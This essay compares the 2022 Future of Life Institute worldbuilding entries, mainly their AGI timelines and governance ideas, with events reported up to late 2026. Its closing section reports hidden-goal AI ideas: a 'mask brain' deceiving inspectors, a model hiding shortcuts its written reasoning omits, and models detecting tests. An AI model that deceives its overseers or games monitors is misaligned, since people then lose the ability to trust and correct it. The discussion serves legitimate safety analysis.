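# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest: Its AGI Scenarios Checked Against Events

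## The contest, its winners and what can fairly be checked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In January 2022 it opened a worldbuilding contest. Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional world in enough consistent detail to set stories in it. FLI asked entrants to imagine the real world in 2045, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years. AGI means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, used a slightly stricter definition in FLI's podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (9 February 2022), describing AGI as at least as good as a human at every task.

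Every entry had to include a timeline that began in 2022. Almost five years of those timelines have now passed, so their early events can be compared with what happened.

### Purpose, rules and prizes

FLI complained that films, novels and news coverage offer almost nothing but bad futures with AI. "We're not trying to push utopia," Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum for *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). She wanted futures that people could work toward. In its launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, FLI said it hoped to get people thinking more positively about the future, collect ideas for its own policy work, find collaborators outside its usual circle and improve its messaging.

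The policy goal had a precedent in the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a similar exercise for which FLI brought 40 or 50 people together in 2019. FLI's Anthony Aguirre recalled on the institute's podcast that the group came up with the idea of AI assistants that owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, as a doctor or lawyer does. The idea led to two published papers.

Entries closed on 15 April 2022. The judges had about a month to choose 20 finalists. The public could then read and comment on the finalists' worlds, and the judges considered those comments when ranking the finalists. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June but did so on 30 June. About 500 groups or individuals registered and 144 finished, according to The Millennium Project's *Millennium Project Team takes 4th Place in the 2045 WORLD BUILD CONTEST* (2022). Those 144 teams had 352 members from 44 countries, according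 to the contest's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*.

FLI advertised $100,000 in prizes, while IEEE Spectrum reported "up to $140,000". Under the launch post's terms, the winner would receive $20,000, two runners-up $10,000 each, five third-place entries $2,000 each and ten fourth-place entries $1,000 each. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of up to $2,000 each. These prizes total at most $70,000, but FLI increased them with team size to encourage teams, and a team of five received double. If every prize went to a team of five, the total would be $140,000, which is probably where the magazine's maximum came from. The advertised $100,000 looks like a round figure between $70,000 and $140,000.

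FLI fixed some facts about 2045 in advance, and every entry had to accept these ground rules:

- AGI is at least five years old by 2045, which puts its arrival in 2040 at the latest.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector of the economy after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy but steady balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
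- No major war or other global catastrophe has taken place.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Within those limits, an entrant had to produce four things: the timeline, with at least two events and one data point (such as a growth rate or life expectancy) for each year; two short stories, each about a day in one person's life in 2045; answers to about thirteen set questions; and a short piece of art, video or music. The questions covered difficult issues, such as how this world had kept AGI safe and how it had avoided an arms race.

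A full timeline covers the 24 years from 2022 to 2045, with at least 48 events and 24 data points. The first five years, 2022 to 2026, have passed or nearly passed, and they account for at least 10 events and 5 data points per entry. A near-term claim is anything that an entry places in those five years, either as an event or as a process already under way.

### The winning worlds

FLI later made a podcast series, *Imagine A World* (2023), about eight entries, which it called the winners. The series ran from September to October 2023 and consists of interviews with the entries' authors. FLI stressed that it endorsed none of their ideas.

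| World | Prize | Authors | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | First | Mako Yass | An AI-designed medicine greatly lengthens life, and everyone owns a nearly equal share of the world's resources. Developers expose an AI system's real intentions through open tests before they release it. |
| Peace Through Prophecy | Second | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich, Holly Oatley | Governments take up new ways of deciding, among them prediction markets, where people trade on future events and the prices act as probability estimates. Better government then makes safe AGI possible. |
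| Core Central | Second | John Burden, Jessica Bland, Henry Shevlin, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Beba Cibralic, Clarissa Rios Rojas | One AGI system with its hub under Antarctica coordinates much of the world's administration. A United Nations agency makes sure that it weighs the values of many cultures. |
| Crossing Points | Second | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke, Tashi Namgyal, Susan Lechelt, Nicol Ogston | Technology changes daily life while people stay much as they were. The stories follow those whom designers tend to overlook, from Indonesian families to American opponents of technology. |
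| Digital Nations | Third | Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley, Tracey Kamande | People join political communities that do not depend on territory. Humans bring up AGIs much as they bring up children, and some AGIs found nations of their own. |
| AI for the People | Third | Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White, J.R. Harris | Citizens chosen at random make laws, and people can earn money from their own data. AI lets humans communicate with other animals. |
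| Hall of Mirrors | Third | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin, Bryce Hidysmith | Developers hold AGI back from practical use while narrower AI remakes society and splits it into media bubbles. |
| Computing Counsel | Third | Mark L, Patrick B, Natalia C | AI advisers help people to decide better. On the way there, advertisers and ad-blocking software fight until the internet in its old form is gone. |

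The authors came from varied backgrounds. Yass, who lives in Auckland, describes himself as a "stray philosopher-designer". The Core Central team came from two Cambridge research centres that study AI and catastrophic risk. One of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), summarised the entry under a different name, Meraki, in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The Digital Nations team was working in Kenya.

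FLI had announced two second prizes and five third prizes, but it awarded three second prizes and four third prizes. It also gave fourth place to a group of entries, including one by a team from the Millennium Project, a futures-research network. Two of the network's founders, Jerome Glenn and Ted Gordon, were on that team.

### Is it fair to check them?

From the start, FLI treated worldbuilding and prediction as separate. It wrote on the contest page that contestants "were not limited to the most probable scenarios". Aguirre said more bluntly on the podcast that nobody would end up living in the imagined worlds, because the real one is too unpredictable, and that a goal is useful for showing people which way to push. On this view, getting 2024 wrong does not count against an entry.

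Before entering the contest, Jackson Wagner, who later shared a second prize, defended it in the comments under the Future of Life Institute's launch post. He described a good worldbuild as "the most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints". He compared it to an ambitious start-up's business plan, such as one in which private rockets fund a satellite network, which then funds a colony on Mars. Such a plan is improbable and far too specific, but still useful to the people trying to carry it out.

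But FLI had also required the worlds to be plausible, and it hoped to take policy ideas from what it called roadmaps, so it matters whether the worlds rest on realistic assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented as kokotajlod, made the most careful objection on this point. He argued that whether the future goes well depends partly on things nobody controls, such as how fast AI improves after AGI, or how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem). Someone who has to write a happy story will assume the most convenient answer to each of these without saying so.

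His example was early 2020. If people had been asked then for hopeful stories about Covid, they would have imagined a virus that spread less easily and killed fewer people, and masks and vaccines that worked better than the real ones. A government that planned from those stories might have ordered lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the disease. Kokotajlo did not object to proposals that would be very hard to carry out, but he wanted entrants to start from a realistic world and then say what people should do in it.

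One of the organisers largely agreed, replying that the interesting cases are those where things turn out well through people's choices rather than luck. After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the thread and admitted that his own entry had some of the same fault. He wrote that his story made the spread of prediction markets look effortless, though he thought it "a bit of a longshot". He was also surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were about large corporations and the climate, and by how few treated alignment as a frightening problem.

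Kokotajlo's distinction helps clarify what a check can show. If an entry assumed that AI would progress slowly and it progressed quickly, the entry misjudged the conditions under which its proposals would have to work. If an entry proposed a new institution and no government set one up, that is weaker evidence against the entry, because the idea may have been unrealistic or it may only be that nobody tried it.

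Other commenters objected to the ground rules. One expected AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no story that obeyed the rules could be plausible. An organiser replied that a rapid takeoff was not certain. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then put the chance of a takeoff lasting more than 60 months at about 20%. That estimate supports the view that the rules described a possible future, but hardly that it was a likely one. He also said FLI had deliberately kept the rest of the world close to the present, to vary one thing at a time.

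FLI decided that there would be no major war, that the three big powers would be in balance and that AGI would exist by 2040, so an entrant deserves neither credit nor blame for those assumptions. If events count against them, the misjudgement is FLI's.

### Why whole timelines fail

Suppose each of the ten events an entry places in 2022 to 2026 had a 90% chance of happening, which is generous for anything specific. If the events were independent, the chance that all ten happened would be about 35% (0.9^10), and the chance that all 48 events up to 2045 happened would be about 0.6%. With a 70% chance for each event, which most people would still call plausible, the chance would be about 3% for the first ten and one in 27 million for the whole timeline.

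Events in a real timeline are not independent. One reform makes the next more likely, which raises the chance of the full sequence, though never above the chance of its least likely step. But if the first step fails, it can cause later ones to fail too.

So it is fairer and more informative to count how many of an entry's separate claims came true than to ask whether its whole timeline did. Nearly every timeline fails as a whole, including any whose author judged every step well. If each event really was 90% likely, about nine of the first ten should happen, and at 70% about seven should. If only one or two happen, the entry described a world very different from the real one.

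### The evidence and the verdicts

The checks use one complete timeline, from an entrant named David Wood. For the eight winning worlds, the checks rely on the winners' posts and interviews and on published summaries of the entries.

Wood is a futurist and blogger who set out principles for steering dangerous technologies in his 2021 book *Vital Foresight*. He submitted his entry on 11 April 2022 and published the timeline five weeks later (Wood, 2022, *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*). He also posted his two stories and his answers to the set questions online, the latter in *Timeline to 2045* (2022). His world is not among FLI's eight winners. It is unclear whether it reached the fourth-place group, because he posted it before FLI had announced any prizes.

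His timeline is useful for comparison because he followed the same rules as the winners, gave a year for every event, and wrote it before the events in question. His answers also show that he expected these events because he saw the 2020s as a turbulent decade whose near-disasters would frighten governments into cooperating. The timeline is still one man's view, and his score doesn't measure how well the winners judged things.

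The sources on the winners vary more in reliability. Wagner described his world in June 2022, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, and CSER published its summary of Core Central the same month. The podcast interviews came out more than a year later, when everyone involved had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. An author may describe an old idea a little differently once part of it has come true, so a claim known only from those interviews counts for less than one in a text from 2022.

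Each near-term claim receives one of four verdicts, as of December 2026:

- Happened: the event took place in substance by the year the entry gives or, if it gives none, by December 2026.
- Partly happened: a recognisable part of it took place, or all of it did but late or on a much smaller scale.
- Did not happen: the time has passed and nothing close to it took place.
- Cannot be judged yet: the claim is too vague to test, the process it describes is still under way, or the evidence is not in.

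Many entries combine several claims in one event, and each claim needs its own verdict. For 2024, Wood describes an engineered virus and a cyber war between Iran and Israel, which together lead to new international commitments. In 2026, a song made entirely by an AI tops the charts and starts a new musical genre. The chart position is easy to look up, but whether the genre is new and what started it are matters of opinion.

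Some claims were also much safer than others. Wood's first event is deadlock in Washington after the 2022 midterm elections, which almost any observer of American politics could have predicted that April. His second, the collapse of a large stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value) with wide repercussions, was a bolder prediction, so a verdict of "happened" would count for more.

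## AI capabilities: how fast, by what route and in whose hands

Every winning world has AGI by 2040 because the contest rules required it. Entrants still had to decide how quickly AI would improve before then, what kind of system would become AGI and who could use it.

### How fast

FLI's limit of 2040 looked early to most AI researchers in 2022, but it was close to the median forecast on Metaculus. AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers that summer for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. On Metaculus, the forecasters' median date for AGI fell sharply in spring 2022 and stood at 2040 by late November, as Max Roser recorded in *AI timelines* (2023) for Our World in Data.

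Wood's timeline was slightly faster than the forecasters'. In it, the last prominent sceptic accepts in 2036 that AGI exists, and in 2038 the AGI improves itself far beyond human understanding.

Hall of Mirrors has perhaps the slowest AI development of the eight winning worlds, but Michael Vassar, one of its three authors, thought even that was too fast. Vassar is a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and was the only one of the three to appear on the Future of Life Institute's programme *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?* He said his best guess was that AGI would come much more slowly than in the story, and that humanity would survive for that reason. He was speaking after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

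Forecasts have since moved the other way. Growiec (2025) reports that the Metaculus median for AGI had reached early 2030 by February 2025. Since then the clearest measurements have come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

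Horizons have since grown fast enough to surprise even people who expected rapid progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had warned in 2022 that contest entrants would assume convenient facts, now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. In an update in the first half of 2026, he cut his estimate of the doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's revised measurements had shown a faster trend than its first set, and newer models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for AI that could automate coding. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three years, but he reduced that to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

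METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a forecast doesn't show that something has happened. Vassar defines AGI as a system better than any human at any task one can reasonably define, and no such system exists. He also gave no date, so his forecast cannot be judged yet. But he did name abilities that set AGI apart. In his world, only Siren, the single AGI, could do important original mathematics or make even the smallest contribution to physics.

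AI has since done important original mathematics without meeting Vassar's definition of AGI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

The reasons Hall of Mirrors gives for slow progress have also matched events poorly. They include the cost of computing, a shortage of experts, and poor funding because AI has become politically divisive. Computing is expensive, but companies have kept paying for it.

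### The plateau and the digital persons

Digital Nations makes the boldest technical claim among the winners. In its world, large language models, the AI systems trained on text that are behind today's chatbots and agents, stall in the near future. AGI comes instead from "digital persons", which are modelled on the brain and run on computers of a different design. Nearly all present computers keep memory and processor apart, an arrangement named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and the team supposed that some discovery would replace it.

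In the team's story, people raise digital persons in nurseries, where they learn by talking and disagreeing with humans and with each other. The team expected a liberal upbringing to work best. Tightly controlled nurseries produce stunted and even suicidal digital persons, while digital persons who are free to explore become content and form attachments. Some later establish their own nations and try to persuade humans to join.

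Two features of digital people's psychology keep this world safe. They are reluctant to upgrade themselves quickly, because a sudden change threatens their sense of who they are. They also become anxious if they have to think too fast, much as a person might panic on a drug that sharpens the senses too far. Conrad Whitaker, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute's *What if we had digital nations untethered to geography?* that the team needed something to prevent a runaway explosion of computing power, so they extended the analogy with people. He also said he wouldn't want to bet on the new computer design.

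These limits would probably not keep AI progress slow, even if digital persons had them. A mind that dislikes thinking faster can still be copied, and a million copies working at a comfortable speed would do a great deal of thinking. The reluctance to upgrade matters only if the AI decides whether to upgrade. In 2026 companies decide that, and they already use their models to help build the next ones.

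The stall did not happen. The models whose growing time horizons surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, including Claude Opus 4.6, are large language models. Developers have changed much about how they train and run these models, but they have not had to replace them with anything like a digital person.

Whitaker thought existing AI was limited to producing interesting combinations of what it had learned. He proposed testing whether it can do more by giving a model everything people had written up to 1905 and seeing if it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

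Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar but more modest test for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

This is some evidence for Whitaker's view, though it rests on only two questions and is hard to reconcile with AI's results in mathematics. Searching for counterexamples does not explain those results. By djbinder's count, only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, slightly less than the share among human results. One likely difference is that a proof can be checked immediately and with little effort, whereas open-ended research needs slow experiments and good judgement about which to run. If so, the remaining limit has more to do with feedback than with an inability to produce anything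 new.

Vassar also expected a plateau. He compared OpenAI's systems to C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, as superhuman in some ways and well below human in others, and thought that something like it might be around for a long time without drastic improvement. AI systems are still uneven in this way, but the plateau has not come.

Mako Yass, who won first prize, worried about the reverse. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, he said To Light was based on the idea that machine learning systems will at some point, quite abruptly, start setting their own strategies and acting in the world. Models now act on their own for long stretches, but developers trained them to do so, and those stretches have lengthened fairly steadily. This is evidence against an abrupt start so far, but only weak evidence about whether a later system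 might change suddenly.

### Who can use it

Several winning worlds keep AGI away from ordinary users. Core Central confines it to one system, although co-author John Burden said in the Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?* that he expected chatbots and image recognition to stay available. In Crossing Points, AGIs are expensive because they are enormous and use huge amounts of energy, and a United Nations consortium oversees them. Governments in the United States and the European Union consult them as oracles that predict the effects of policies. The public sees AGIs debate philosophy on television but seldom deals with one, and instead uses simpler tools such as household robots and a personal tutor called SkillJump.

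To explain the team's thinking, one of the two members interviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?* said that people imagine AI living in the cloud, when it really sits in data centres that consume a lot of energy. She added that ChatGPT had reportedly cost $100 million to train and was nowhere close to AGI, so AGI would cost far more.

She was right that building such systems is expensive. But once a company has paid for a model, each use costs little by comparison. High fixed costs also give the company a strong reason to sell to as many people as it can. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them can use models close to the best.

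Companies hold some capability back, mainly to prevent misuse. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. So Crossing Points' claim that the public seldom encounters the most advanced AI has not come true in the form it gave. It is too early to judge whether AGI itself will end up as a regulated oracle.

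Hall of Mirrors comes closer on this point. In it, Google DeepMind keeps Siren under quarantine, screens everyone who works with it and monitors even people who have only heard its music. It releases a few selected books and compositions to the outside world. Mathematicians in 2026 are in a faintly similar position when they read proofs from laboratories' internal models, which they cannot use themselves. But laboratories publish such results for others to build on, while Vassar's DeepMind wants Siren to have almost no effect on the world.

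### Separate realities

In Hall of Mirrors, lesser AI transforms society while Siren stays locked away. It could in principle replace all office workers, but they keep their jobs, spend their days on office politics and recover with AI therapists. People drift into media bubbles with little in common. Vassar described a feedback loop in which a commercial or open-source product reaches a person early, learns what holds their attention and draws them further in. The largest bubble is a Chinese one built on Confucian values, and he guessed that the second largest might be hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornographic worlds.

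The team's own 2022 summary, which Wagner reproduced, made the more testable claim that most people would have no idea how to tell a human stranger from an artificial one in the metaverse (a shared virtual world). In text, this has largely happened. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at once and then say which was which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

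It is harder to establish whether AI can pull people into different realities, but two experiments from 2026 are relevant. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied slower and more hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade users moved it by 21 points.

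On this evidence, chatbots are strongly persuasive when they argue openly but only weakly so when they quietly slant their everyday answers. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about hidden manipulation. It is less relevant to Vassar's bubbles, which form over many years because products give people more of what already attracts them, a process neither experiment tested. It is too early to judge whether AI will fracture society.

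### Talking with animals

AI for the People has the most unusual capability among the winners, a translation system called Lorax. A person with a brain implant hears a dog bark, blinks to choose translation and hears the meaning in English. Chi Rainer Bornfree, the team's creative lead, expected the vocabulary to be limited and wasn't sure humans would ever be able to answer. Bornfree recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?* that the idea came partly from research on pigs.

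Briefer and colleagues published a study of this kind in March 2022, *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*. They trained a neural network on 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, and it could tell calls made in good situations from calls made in bad ones about 92% of the time. Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, used a statistical model to guess which elephant a call was meant for. The model was right 27.5% of the time, against about 8% by chance. Elephants also reacted more strongly to recordings of calls originally addressed to them.

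Researchers can tell an animal's mood, and sometimes whom it is addressing, from the sound of a call. Lorax would need a meaning for each call that holds across situations, and some way to check the translation with the animal. The idea was a fair extension of real research, but it is too early to judge the breakthrough.

### Wood's AI events

Wood's dates allow a more direct check.

| Claim | Wood's year | Verdict in December 2026 |
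|---|---|---|
| AI-driven fake news provokes riots that kill more than 10,000 people | 2023 | Did not happen |
| A song created entirely by AI tops the charts | 2026 | Partly happened |
| AI discovers and explains a profound new way of looking at mathematics | 2031 | Partly happened, about five years early |
| New theories of fundamental physics follow from it | 2031 | Cannot be judged yet |
| AI convincingly passes the Turing test | 2033 | Happened, eight years early |
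| The staunchest critics are impressed by its common sense | 2033 | Cannot be judged yet |
| An AI novel tops the bestseller list, and an AI film wins Oscars | 2035 and 2036 | Cannot be judged yet |
| The last major sceptic accepts that AGI exists | 2036 | Cannot be judged yet |

The song is a close call. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country download sales chart, where a few thousand purchases can be enough. In January 2026 a partly AI-made song topped Spotify's Swedish chart, but the music industry's trade body kept it off the official national chart. Neither was quite an entirely artificial song at the top of a main chart.

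The word "explains" is doubtful for mathematics, because AI has settled famous problems but human understanding has not always kept up. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video of an author explaining each paper.

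Wood also got the order wrong. He put new mathematics two years before a convincing Turing test, but AI passed the test in 2025 and the wave of mathematical results followed in 2026. He may have thought ordinary conversation was harder because it draws on common sense, which AI researchers had struggled with for decades.

Wood's timeline and the winning worlds that expected a plateau clearly tended to underestimate how fast AI capabilities would advance. The contest's format probably contributed, because authors who had to fill 24 years and reach AGI by 2040 had good reason to space out the milestones. Wood erred in the other direction on the riots, expecting AI to cause mass violence within a year even though he thought it was more than a decade from holding a convincing conversation.

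## Governing AI: better institutions, a shared alarm or one central system

AI has advanced faster than most of the winning worlds assumed, so governments have less time to prepare for AGI than those scenarios allowed. Three of the winning worlds, Peace Through Prophecy, To Light and Core Central, explain in detail how humanity brings AGI under control. Most of this happens in the 2030s and 2040s, but each scenario includes early steps that can be compared with actual events.

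### Peace Through Prophecy

Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, started from the view that today's governments decide too slowly and too badly to handle AGI. His main evidence was their response to Covid.

In his story, the improvement begins by accident. In 2024 China launches a campaign to have local governments automate administration with AI. Most provinces make mild reforms like those of Estonia, which offers nearly all its public services online. Some go further and let economic models adjust certain taxes, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. The experiments raise economic growth, so rival cities and then rival countries copy them. Each reform makes the next one easier, because a government with better forecasts can see which other changes are worth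 making.

The United States eventually adopts futarchy, a system proposed by the economist Robin Hanson in which voters choose the goals and prediction markets choose the policies. Congress stops passing laws and instead debates an index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a positive forecast passes automatically if it meets a few basic conditions, such as respecting people's rights.

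Better government does not stop an arms race in the 2030s. In 2038 AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive stance, and each side's moves provoke the other's. For about a day the United States and China each believe the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. Wagner called this the Flash Crash War, after the sudden stock market crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another.

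In 2040 the great powers adopt the Delhi Accords, which merge the top laboratories into one Alignment Project, nationalise chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research and cap economic growth. Companies and individuals can still use less powerful AI through controlled access.

The Chinese step partly happened, about a year late. Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, but it was mainly about industry. Local governments took up AI in large numbers only in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, governments in cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen were using generative AI within two months, but the central government had not announced whether it would adopt DeepSeek. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, gave more than 20,000 civil servants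 AI support in early February. Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 "AI employees" later that month, Shenzhen Government Online reported. In August the State Council sent every provincial government *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which covers public administration among other subjects.

So local governments copied each other quickly, as Wagner supposed, though they moved before the national instruction. They adopted reforms closer to his mild ones than to his radical ones. Futian's assistants corrected the format of documents with more than 95% accuracy, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). A newer version can break down complex tasks and make some decisions by itself, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). The local prediction markets did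 not happen, and China bans nearly all betting outside its state lotteries.

### Markets that forecast and markets that decide

Prediction markets have grown enormously, mostly in the United States. In October 2024 an appeals court allowed the exchange Kalshi to offer contracts on that year's elections, and traders put more than $3 billion into a rival platform's market on the presidential race. AI systems have also become good forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

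No national government lets markets decide policy. Hanson's abstract for the Devcon talk *Public epistemics and futarchy* mentions "substantial crypto-based trials" of market governance, but much of the official reaction has been hostile. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses a new Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime. A university report, *How Markets Price Reality*, treats the markets as a problem for public institutions, partly because they give people a financial stake in public processes.

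This counts against Wagner's chain of events, in which good forecasts lead to good decisions. Forecasts have improved and become cheap, but governments still decide much as they did before, perhaps because a lack of reasons to act on forecasts was a bigger problem than a lack of forecasts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues more broadly that forecasts have almost never led to demonstrably better decisions.

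Some people also doubt that futarchy would work if a government tried it. A reader of Wagner's post pointed to *Issues with Futarchy*, a 2021 essay in which Vaintrob concluded that the effective altruism community should not spend resources promoting futarchy. Her first worry was the index, because if GDP counted for a lot in it, the markets would favour a law requiring people to spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills. She also expected the beliefs of rich traders to count for more than those of poor ones. And a policy that raised welfare for 20 years and then ruined it for a century would probably pass, because few traders would wait that long for their money.

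Hanson himself had pointed out a related problem, that bets on the end of the world never pay out, so markets would tend to underprice the risk of extinction. This is particularly awkward for Peace Through Prophecy, where markets help governments see that misaligned AI could wipe out humanity. Wagner's plot partly avoids the problem, because a near-war raises the alarm and the markets then help to choose a response. Real markets could also take bets on warning signs that would precede a catastrophe.

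Another objection is that market prices can reflect what a decision reveals about the world as well as what it causes. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the markets with a company board that is thinking of dismissing its chief executive. The board runs two markets in the future share price, one that cancels all bets unless he goes and one that cancels them unless he stays, and compares the prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a wasteful statue celebrating prosperity. Only a country with a strong economy would approve the statue, so traders expect welfare to be high if it goes ahead, and the market approves it even though it does slight harm.

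In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson defended futarchy against a different list of ten objections, replying that five of them describe difficulties any system of government would face. This fairly answers the worry about the index, since elected politicians also pursue statistics that make them look good, but it does not resolve the problem of bets on extinction.

Wagner didn't expect events to follow his story. "But in the real world, I don’t think we’ll be so lucky," he wrote, adding that futarchy would need people to promote it and find good uses for it. He also acknowledged that improving government takes a long time and might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030. Because AI is advancing so quickly, this slowness looks like the plan's biggest weakness.

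### To Light

Mako Yass thought that clear evidence of danger would move governments more than abstract arguments about the future. To Light therefore depends on what he called a "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory", which has four steps:

1. Researchers build tools to decode how an AI system stores its knowledge. They look for facts that any capable system must know, such as that the sky and the ocean are both blue and that one is above the other. As they match more of these relations, fewer interpretations fit, and each idea they decode helps with the next.
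2. They find the process by which the system asks itself questions, and insert their own. The system does not know that an outsider is asking, so it should answer honestly.
3. They ask what it expects to follow its release. One question is how many human bodies there will be in the solar system a thousand years after it gets unmonitored access to the internet. Yass preferred such physical questions because he trusted the parts of a system that handle human language least.
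4. If the answers are frightening, the researchers take them to world leaders. Governments halt risky work everywhere and form an alliance that every advanced AI laboratory must join.

He chose "cataclysmic" over "catastrophic" because an enormous change might be good, and he did not want leaders to forbid all such changes permanently. He did not offer the demonstration as proof that a system is safe, since a reassuring answer could be false. An alarming answer could also have an innocent explanation, such as people choosing to live in another form. The method only has to expose real danger some of the time.

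Yass also published a serious objection to his own plan. A capable system might expect researchers to inspect its thoughts and build a "mask brain", a large set of thoughts that sincerely believes it is loyal to humanity. A much smaller "shadow brain" would keep the original goal, perhaps encrypted, and take over once nobody was watching. Researchers who sampled the system's thoughts would nearly always find the mask. Hiding humans' existence from the system wouldn't help, because it could work out from its training data that somebody had made it. Yass admitted that he had no solution, but he hoped there might be a stage when researchers could read a system's thoughts and it had not yet realised that it had makers.

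In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the decoding would probably be the same project in practice as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. That field has made progress on his first step. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary defence.

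Today's models also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which is far easier to read than the format Yass expected. But Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) shows how easily that reasoning can become misleading. During one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is much milder than a mask brain because it needs no hidden plan, and penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can be enough to stop that reasoning from matching its behaviour.

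Models have also become better at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that the best model they studied could usually tell test conversations from real ones, though not as well as people could. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. That strengthens the case for Yass's approach of reading a system's thoughts without its knowledge, and makes the mask-brain objection more pressing.

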